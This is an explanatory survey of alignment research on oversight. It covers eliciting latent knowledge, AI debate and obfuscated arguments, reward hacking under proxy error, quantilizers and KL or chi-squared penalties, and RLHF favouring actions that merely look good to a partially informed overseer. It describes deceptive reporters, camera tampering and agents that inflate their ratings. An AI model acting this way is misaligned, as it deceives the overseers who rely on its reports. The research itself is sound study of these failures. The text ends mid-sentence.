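Sometimes the overseer needs to know how the agent chose. In Taylor's example of a string that must not come from a one-way function, an honest agent picks at random. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* offers an incentive for this case based on *entropy*, which measures how spread out a random choice is. Choosing evenly among 2^k options has k bits of entropy, so a random 400-bit string has 400 bits. An agent that picks a random 100-bit x and submits O(111x) has at most 100 bits, however random its strings look.

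Taylor's objective rewards the average score of the agent's answers and penalises their distribution for straying from a reference distribution q. If α is the weight on the penalty, the best distribution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

q(y) × e^(R(y)/α).

The objective has a single best solution, so the agent can no longer choose arbitrarily among high-scoring answers. When q is uniform, moving away from q is the same as losing entropy.

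Choosing α can be difficult. Suppose 10,000 answers score 0 for every one that scores 1. With α = 0.1, each good answer is about 22,000 times as likely as each poor one, and the agent gives a good answer 69% of the time. With α = 0.5, each good answer is only 7.4 times as likely, and the agent gives one less than 0.1% of the time. Taylor wasn't sure that one setting could always preserve both performance and variety.

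The overseer also has to measure the entropy, which Christiano considered the more basic problem. With 100-bit inputs, the dishonest agent could submit about 2^50 strings before it was likely to repeat one. Training a second model to estimate each string's probability doesn't help either, because that model can't distinguish the dishonest strings from random ones any better than the overseer can.

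Taylor replied that the agent could state a probability for each bit and let an outside process draw it. The entropy is then easy to calculate, but producing a good answer one bit at a time may be hard. She also suggested building the answer from reversible steps and penalizing the agent for any leftover information. Christiano objected that if nothing was left over, anyone could work backwards from the answer to the agent's whole computation, and such cases may not be the hard ones. Taylor agreed that the method failed for the one-way function if leftover information was allowed.

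### Eliciting latent knowledge

Asking questions is a more flexible way to get information than using a fixed explanation or a measure of randomness. Christiano and colleagues studied how to train a system to answer questions honestly. Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI runs the locks, doors and other machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a camera's view of the room and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate how good the predicted videos look, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan whose predicted video the model rates highest.

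A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then take the diamond. People rate the predicted video highly because it appears to show the diamond on its pedestal. The video accurately predicts what the camera will show, but to make it, the predictor almost certainly had to represent the picture somewhere in its calculations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting the system to report such facts.

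More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI finds ways to fool them. They considered training a *reporter*, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, such as those where a weaker AI runs the building and any tampering is obvious. Developers would train the reporter on those scenes and hope it stays honest on harder ones.

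Two very different reporters do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
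|---|---|---|
| Diamond visibly safe | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond visibly stolen | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, picture in front of the camera | No | Yes |

Training contains only scenes like the first two, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If people mislabel even a few scenes, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. If training produces the simulator, an AI that picks plans using its answers still has a reason to tamper with the camera.

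The argument shows only that this training could fail. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method with no plausible counterexample. One of them, the "builder", proposes a way to train the reporter, and another, the "breaker", describes a situation in which it goes wrong. To keep these situations simple, they suppose that both the predictor and the person reason with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of which facts depend on which, with probabilities attached. They acknowledge that real networks are messier, but doubt that the mess would make honesty easier to train. They also say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find.

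If the data can't separate the two reporters, developers might reward some other property that only the translator has. The simulator gives the same answer whenever the plan and the video are the same, whatever else the predictor has worked out, so developers could favour reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and use them to sample from the answers a person would consider possible. If people would think the diamond 90% likely to be there, the reporter says "yes" 90% of the time, so its answers vary without carrying any information about the diamond. When simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this method is also simpler than translating, so a preference for simple reporters doesn't rule it out.

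Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022. In the Alignment Research Center researcher's more recent account, the agenda has moved a long way from training reporters. It centres on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unchecked cases resemble checked ones.

The post illustrates this by estimating an average over the whole numbers up to 2^30, where each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 540 with the value +1 and 460 with −1, an ordinary sample estimate is 80/1,000 = 0.08. The alternative starts with a reason to expect the values to balance and adjusts only for the numbers checked, which gives 80/2^30, or about 0.00000007. If the starting assumption is wrong, this estimate is wrong too. The researcher hopes that some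 structure would then explain why, and that someone could find it and add it to the calculation.

Applied to a trained network, such an estimate could give the probability of a catastrophic failure that no test has triggered. This would help people judge methods like Ramanujan's intuitions in cases nobody can check. So far, the best results are for simple networks with random weights and artificial inputs. The researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial example of using a network's structure to improve an estimate, and they have spent little time on real data.

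*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the part of the agenda closest to ELK. It would identify outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, such as a video that shows a diamond only because the camera is filming a picture of one. The researcher thinks it could solve both deception and reward hacking, but reports that nobody has stated this hope as a precise conjecture and that the work is "mostly on the back burner".

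### Debate between perfect players

A reporter has no opponent to contradict it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might go for a large change to a program. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

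A judge working alone can check an answer that comes with a short proof, such as a completed Sudoku. The 2018 proposal included a theorem that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with limited time can decide every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as deciding who wins certain large board games. Most researchers believe that such problems generally have no short proofs.

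Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read very little. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of about a million (2^20) logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. Her opponent, Bob, names one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate, then Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, and checks that single step. That is 23 bits, or log₂(size) + 3 for a circuit of any size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. They did this by having the debaters argue over the judge's own computation in the same way.

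### Obfuscated arguments

Bob has to find the wrong step, which a player with unlimited computing power can always do. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a player with limited computing power can fail to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem using a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but neither debater can find its factors.

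Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. Alice divides whichever interval he disputes into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. Unless Bob is extraordinarily lucky, the debate ends at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge sides with Alice.

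Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so an overseer who could read her mind still wouldn't find it. Debate was meant to reveal the negative arguments that an agent would keep to itself, but here neither debater has one. Barnes reported that arguments with flaws like this arose naturally in early experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one remedy in 2024, which is to make Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest debater can then win without extraordinary computing power, but has to write a great deal. For a program, this would mean documenting every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

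### Replacing objections with probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. If Bob's estimates for the new subclaims imply a probability for the old one that differs in the direction she named, she earns a reward proportional to the difference. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

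In the example with two primes, Bob can say that x is certainly not prime and that each interval has about a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice would profit by pointing to an interval where he is badly wrong, but she doesn't know which one that is. If she picks one at random, it probably contains no factor, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. After another round of the same kind, he is off by about 0.01. Alice can't exploit Bob's ignorance because his estimates already reflect exactly how much he doesn't know.

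The same answer would work for a dishonest Bob if x were prime. He could still give each interval a 10% chance of containing a factor, and an honest Alice could again point only to errors of 0.1, even though his conclusion would be completely wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be *ρ-stable*. For any ε, if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing.

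An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10, because ten small chances of error can add up. An argument from many independent sources can have a lower ρ than its number of subclaims. Suppose a claim depends on support from a majority of 600 studies, and 400 support it. At least 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a probability ε of being wrong, the average number wrong is 400ε, so the chance that 100 or more are wrong is at most 400ε/100 = 4ε, which gives the argument a ρ of 4 even though it has 600 subclaims.

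Write d for the number of rounds in which Alice breaks down a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob, not too much more complex than she is, who holds her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

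Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, provided that Bob responds well to any strategy she adopts. Stability matters only for the first result. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it even when it is true, so the protocol will reject some answers that both debaters know are correct. Rejecting a correct answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it could exclude much of mathematics, where a proof usually needs every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such claims to software that checks formal proofs.

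The theorem's conditions are strict. If ρ is 4 and the debate has five rounds, guaranteeing correct answers on more than 95% of questions requires Alice to have a stable argument she can fully answer on all but about two questions in a million. Bob's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so q has to stay small. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and it constructs him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

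The original 2025 preprint also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version described here instead uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Three researchers who found and fixed the error joined as authors.

### A simpler protocol and its limit

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen have since removed several of the restrictions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Bob gives no probabilities. He first calculates how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in its subclaims, measured by its *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals ρ. If this sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend it. After d rounds, a human judges the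 one small claim that remains.

With the 600 studies, Bob picks at random among the 400 that Alice says support her. If her conclusion is false, at least 100 of those 400 don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim, even if he doesn't know which studies are bad. If Alice instead relies on 50 supporting studies out of 99, one bad study would overturn the majority. Her ρ is then 50, so under a limit of 4 she loses immediately.

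Repeating this for d rounds catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates on the same question give a 95% chance of catching a false answer. By comparison, a complete check would involve about 9.5 billion small claims if each claim had 99 subclaims. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses. The guarantee now holds for each individual question instead of on average, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does.

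A single debate used as a training score resembles Saunders's penalties, with a known lower limit on the chance of detection. The same problem with false alarms arises if the human judge makes mistakes. If the judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong at random, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates, and a dishonest one may lose only about 1.1%. Honesty still scores slightly better, but training would need tens of thousands of debates to detect the difference reliably. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem, where human judgments are correct by definition.

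Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a method can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers, then any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgments. For ρ = 4 and d = 5 rounds, that is about 920. The result covers arguments whose final claims are all different, and it holds even if Bob is honest and can see Alice's whole argument. A better protocol would have to use another regularity in how people judge.

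For some stable arguments, an opponent may be unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives a method for a single AI to prove its answer to a verifier, provided the answer would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it changed. Li and colleagues show that this condition also implies a low ρ. However, the method requires the whole computation to be specified at the start, whereas a debater can choose how to break it down as the debate proceeds.

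Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can influence what else the judge comes to believe. If 400 studies support a claim, Alice can choose which ones to discuss and in what order. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied a debate with cross-examination and measured a trade-off between success at the task and how much the transcript conveyed about a hidden variable. They argue that overseers should evaluate the transcript as well as the verdict.

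All of these protocols eventually reduce a claim to questions that a human can answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory behind them should be about learning rather than computing power, because an AI's advantage over people probably comes more from facts it has learned and they haven't. An AI trained on millions of medical records might recognise a dangerous combination of drugs from a faint pattern across all of them. It could break its claim down into claims about individual patients, but a doctor who checked a few of those would not see the pattern.

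## The view that optimisation must be limited because the match is never exact

Other researchers expect some error to remain in every approval score, however much the overseer knows. They ask how much harm a given error does as the agent optimises harder, and how to stop before the harm outweighs the gain.

### Choosing the best of 1,000

The simplest way to optimise a score is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a system generates n candidate actions and takes the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

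Suppose the candidates' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution averages 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. Half the variance of the scores is error, as it was for the three patches in the discussion of the optimizer's curse, so the true value of the highest-scoring candidate averages half of 4.58, or 2.29.

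That is disappointing, but the choice was still right. Each score is twice the candidate's expected true value, so the relaxed form of the matching condition holds with a multiplier of 2.

If the true values stay the same but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, then one error in 100 is above 10, and one in a million is above 1,000. (A standard normal variable exceeds 10 less than once in 10^23 draws.) This error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

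| Candidates | Top score, normal error | Its true value | Top score, heavy-tailed error | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 56 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 1,770 | 0.003 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring candidate is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its true value is about the same as a random candidate's. Searching harder makes this worse. A candidate that scores 4 has a true value of about 1 on average, while one that scores 56 has a true value of about 0.05, so someone who knew how the errors were distributed would not choose the candidates with the highest scores.

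### Penalties for straying from a reference policy

Developers who use RLHF already limit optimisation. They start from a *reference policy*, π₀, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training, and maximise

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions the new policy takes. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours actions that the old one rarely took. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is used in the hope that the score stays accurate for answers like those it was trained on.

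Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. For any target score, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true value is light-tailed, such policies can be little or no better than the reference policy.

The proof uses policies that make very large, very rare errors more common but still rare. With the error from the table, suppose a policy raises the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100. Its average score rises by about 20, and its divergence is only 0.08. Suppose a second policy raises the frequency of errors above one million from one in 10^12 to one in 100,000. Its average score also rises by about 20, but its divergence is only 0.00015. When true values are standard normal, a divergence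 of d allows their average to rise by at most √(2d), so the average true value can rise by at most 0.4 under the first policy and 0.02 under the second.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the score and the divergence would both grow, so true value could grow too. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed level. An agent can then raise its score further by making its rare errors more extreme, and offset the added divergence by giving worse ordinary answers.

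They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it even if the error averages zero at every level of true value. In one of their examples, actions worth between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other actions have no error. Actions worth 6 or more are so rare that, among actions scoring at least 6, they are outnumbered by more than a million to one by actions worth between −1 and 1 with large positive errors. However high the cut-off score, the actions that pass it are worth no more than about 1 on average.

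Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of error real reward models have. The larger model's scores for chatbot-written text looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores, and found that a policy using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. This is decent evidence that the errors of these two models are light-tailed, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

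Other researchers had already seen true performance fall when they optimised small reward models too hard. Kwa and colleagues reason that if the errors are light-tailed, the likely cause is dependence between error and value, because whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make an answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain RLHF's success so far.

An obvious remedy is to cap the score, since a bounded error can't be heavy-tailed. This does no harm in some tasks, but a stock-trading agent with a capped score has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one, which is the mistake the agent made at the bridge.

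### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit on optimisation that doesn't depend on the shape of the error. Her *quantilizer* ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take in its place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

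The guarantee holds because a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks each of the top actions 100 times as often as the reference distribution does, and never picks the rest. Any hidden harm that is never negative is therefore, on average, at most 100 times as large as under the reference distribution. In general, the maximum factor is 1/q.

Suppose that one in a million of the actions a person would take in the agent's place causes hidden damage of 10,000. The person's average damage is then 0.01 per action, and the quantilizer's is at most 1. If the damaging action has the highest score, a maximiser takes it every time and does damage of 10,000 per action.

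Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes no action more than n times as likely. But under the same limit, the quantilizer achieves a higher true value. In the example with normal errors, picking at random from the top 0.1% gives an average true value of 2.38, against 2.29 for the best of 1,000. MIRI reports Taylor's general result that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense. With the heavy-tailed error, the same quantilizer averages only 0.06, because it can't gain value that the score doesn't track, though it still limits the damage.

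*When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the intuition behind the assumption. People who write a reward function may forget to penalise some failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. If hidden errors can only make an action's true value lower than its score, and they are small on average under the reference distribution, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed value.

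The same arithmetic shows two weaknesses. The reference distribution has to be fairly safe to start with, since a bound of 100 times a large cost is useless as a guarantee. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. An agent that separately quantilizes ten decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as the reference policy would, so the guarantee is worthless if the harm comes from the sequence as a whole. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it requires a form of independence between the costs.

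A quantilizer might also build a maximiser and let it make the decisions, since that could earn a high score. MIRI answers that the reference distribution can give this step a low probability. The quantilizer would then rarely take it, as with any other unusual action.

### What a correlation can guarantee

A reward function usually seems reasonable to its designers because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by this property. A score is *r-correlated* if its correlation with true value is r > 0 over the situations and actions that come up under a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the score has lower true value than the reference policy.

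In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designers want short journeys and reward high average speed, which goes with short journeys under normal driving. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up but the drivers stuck on the ramps never arrive.

Such a correlation doesn't give the matching condition, as the patches with hidden flaws showed, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it does give a guarantee, which weakens as the agent moves away from the reference policy. Measure score and true value in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

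gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of distance from the reference policy. For each action, we divide how often the new policy takes it by how often the reference policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's actions, minus one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes each of its actions ten times as often as the reference policy does, so the average ratio is 10 and χ² is 9.

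The bound comes from splitting the score into r times the true value plus √(1 − r²) times a noise term. The noise term is uncorrelated with true value and has a standard deviation of 1. A policy at a distance of χ² can raise the average of any such noise term by at most √χ². In the worst case, the noise term rises by that much, and true value accounts for the rest of the gain in score.

The bound implies training to maximise the average score minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the score. The penalty is therefore larger when the correlation is weaker. χ² penalises very unusual actions much more heavily than KL, the usual RLHF penalty. It also compares how often the trained and reference policies reach each situation, while the usual penalty compares only what they do there. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks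 close to the reference policy action by action, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five settings. This table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with a χ² penalty on situations and actions.

| Setting | Reference policy | Score, no penalty | Score, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
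|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty ended up worse than the reference policy, while all those trained with the penalty improved on it. In the traffic and insulin settings, the penalised policy achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic setting it achieved only about 11%. The proxy score there leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and staying near the reference policy evidently prevented most of the available gains. The usual KL penalty on actions raised the chatbot's reward to 16.81, but it made no real difference to the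 pandemic policy and left the insulin policy slightly worse than the reference.

These figures make every kind of penalty look better than it would in practice. For each kind, Laidlaw and colleagues report the result at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers couldn't choose the strength this way, because they can't measure the true reward. The chatbot's "true" reward was also only the score from a larger reward model.

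### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this work. They consider every true reward that has the given correlation with the score, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable one. The solution is a similar bound:

gain in true value ≥ r × gain in score − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in score)²).

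It is stronger because part of the distance from the reference policy goes into raising the score, and only the rest can cause hidden harm. A quantilizer illustrates both bounds. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with a high correlation of 0.8.

| Share of actions kept | Gain in score | Guaranteed by the first bound | Guaranteed by the second bound | Gain if everything is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
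| Top half | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| Top tenth | 1.76 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | −4.13 | −3.62 | 2.13 |

A designer who knows only the correlation can be sure that keeping the top quarter by score is an improvement, but can't be sure of this for the top tenth. But if score and value are jointly normal, stronger selection keeps raising the expected value. The designer can't tell from the correlation alone whether stronger selection will keep helping or stop helping, and most of the disagreement about how tightly to limit optimisation is about which case is more typical.

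In the same five settings, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method and competitive true rewards. The better worst-case results are unsurprising, since they trained for the worst case. For a more independent test, they drew 1,000 possible reward functions at random for each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic settings. Their basic method had a higher average and a lower variance over most of the range of correlations.

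They also found that the earlier method undertrained the second neural network it uses to estimate the distance between policies. As a result, some policies still reached situations that the reference policy never did. A correlation measured under the reference policy gives no information about those situations, and neither bound applies. More training greatly reduced this problem. The right value of r still has to be guessed. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each setting and picked the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

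### How much a safe score would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that, for a very capable agent, designers would need an impossible amount of information to make the score so good that no limit on optimisation is necessary.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designers fix a score before the agent learns about its environment. The score depends only on the outcome, meaning the whole history of what happens. The agent then learns how the environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected score. The researchers compare that policy's true value with two baselines. The first is the best policy anyone could pick without knowing anything about the environment or the designers' wishes, which they liken to a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and is useless but harmless. The second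 is a superintelligent agent that maximises an arbitrary score and would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two baselines.

Their main theorem gives the least information about true value, in bits, that the score must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here D is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome, scaled by the safety threshold. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest of these chances. Dividing by p matters because most acceptable outcomes won't be available in the actual environment, so the designers need a long list of them that the agent can go down until it finds one it can reach.

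For example, if true values run from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the arbitrary score gives results very close to zero (0.001 in the formula), then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the score must contain at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two given answers supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 billion comparisons.

The theorem makes the designers' job very hard by assuming that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups with the same value. The number p then refers to groups, and they argue that it stays tiny if similar outcomes tend to be available in the same environments. That seems doubtful for broad groups. "The power grid runs much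 as it did last year" covers an enormous number of histories, and a capable agent could bring about one of them in almost any environment. A single group like that brings p close to 1, and the required information falls to a few bits. So the theorem is a warning about scores that generalise badly, but it does not show how badly real scores generalise.

The theorem also covers only scores that depend on outcomes. It doesn't apply when an overseer approves or rejects a plan before anyone carries it out, as in Christiano's approval-directed agents and in MONA, because the overseer is then judging the action. Approval given after the overseer has seen the outcome is within its scope.

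A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", supports limiting the agent. However few bits the designers can supply, there is some score and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline. The theorem doesn't identify the right level or guarantee that a score the designers already have will work.

### Delegating some decisions and not others

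Designers can also limit an agent by restricting which decisions they hand over to it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when a person should let an agent decide. They assume that both are Bayesians who maximise expected utility and that the person is unsure what the agent believes and wants.

Their strictest case is a person who would rather delegate to the agent than choose for herself, whatever the decision. Under some technical assumptions, including that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, they prove that this requires near-perfect alignment. For any two actions, if the person would prefer the first after learning everything about the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must prefer it too. This is close to the matching condition from the person's side, with a ranking in place of equal expectations,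 and it also has to hold for every action.

Delegating a narrow class of decisions requires much less. In one of their examples, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The agent is timid but well informed. It says 60% whenever rain is coming and 40% whenever it isn't. The person is offered a bet that wins 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. When x is 0.5, her expected gain is zero if she decides for herself, while the agent bets only when it will rain and gains 0.25 on average. When x is 0.9, both would refuse the bet. For every x, delegating is at least as good as deciding for herself. Yet if she heard the agent say 60%, she would know that rain was certain and want to accept the bet at 0.9, which the agent would still turn down.

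Herrmann and colleagues compare using an agent with imperfect values to hiring a financial adviser whose fees the client would rather not pay. Such an agent can be worth using if it knows more than the person or can do things the person can't. But a more capable agent also gets into different situations, and some of them, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, may be worse than anything the person would have faced alone.

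### The price of limits

A limit based on a reference policy penalises unusual actions whether they are good or bad. Suppose finding a new drug takes ten steps, and the reference policy gets each one right a tenth of the time. The reference policy finds the drug once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 finds it at most once in 10 million, even if the score identifies the drug perfectly. The KL and χ² penalties have the same effect, since a policy that reliably found the drug would be very far from the reference. This problem closely resembles Christiano's objection to refusing whatever an overseer doesn't understand. Competition between developers makes both kinds of restraint harder to maintain.

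Those who favour limits mostly accept that limits sacrifice some benefits. MIRI's announcement says that agents which avoid extreme strategies reduce both the benefits and the risks of very capable AI. This trade makes sense if the worst outcomes are irreversible or much worse than the best ones are good. Taylor also suggested an agent that keeps its impact low in a specified domain and optimises freely elsewhere. That could recover some of the lost value if the designers know in advance which domains are dangerous.

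Marklund and colleagues treat the lost value as an open problem, and hope that agents can keep learning what people want while working. The score would then improve as the agent became more capable, and the limit on optimisation could be loosened. But people can only correct mistakes they notice, so this works only as long as they can still see the effects of the agent's actions.

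## What approval training selects for when the evaluator sees less than the agent

An overseer who sees less than the agent will misjudge some of its actions. If the agent can't predict or influence these mistakes, they are noise, and training needs more data but still favours the better actions. If the agent's choices affect when the overseer makes mistakes, training favours choices that lead the overseer to rate its actions too highly. Which case is typical largely determines how much the overseer needs to know and how tightly developers have to limit optimisation.

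### An overseer who fills in the gaps

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF selects for when people see only part of what happened. In their model, each run of the agent passes through a sequence of states, s, with a total true value of U(s). The overseer sees only O(s), such as the lines that the run leaves in a log. From those lines the overseer forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced them. The score is the average true value under that belief:

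R(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × U(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible sequences s′.

The overseer uses these averages to choose between two runs at a time, following the Bradley-Terry formula. Ordinary RLHF treats the choices as if the overseer had seen everything. Lang and colleagues proved that if the same states always produce the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns R up to a constant. It therefore selects the policy with the highest average score, meaning the one whose runs look best to the overseer.

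The overseer's belief may or may not be reasonable, but it doesn't change with the agent's policy. If the overseer knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, every policy's average score would equal its average true value. This would hold even if the overseer saw nothing, because they could calculate the average directly. Lang and colleagues consider such perfect knowledge and reasoning unrealistic. Their formula still assumes that the overseer chooses more consistently than real people do.

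The overseer overestimates a run by R(s) − U(s) if that is positive, and underestimates it by U(s) − R(s) if that is positive. Averaging over all the runs that a policy produces gives its average overestimation, E⁺, and its average underestimation, E⁻. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures relative to a reference policy, normally the truly best one:

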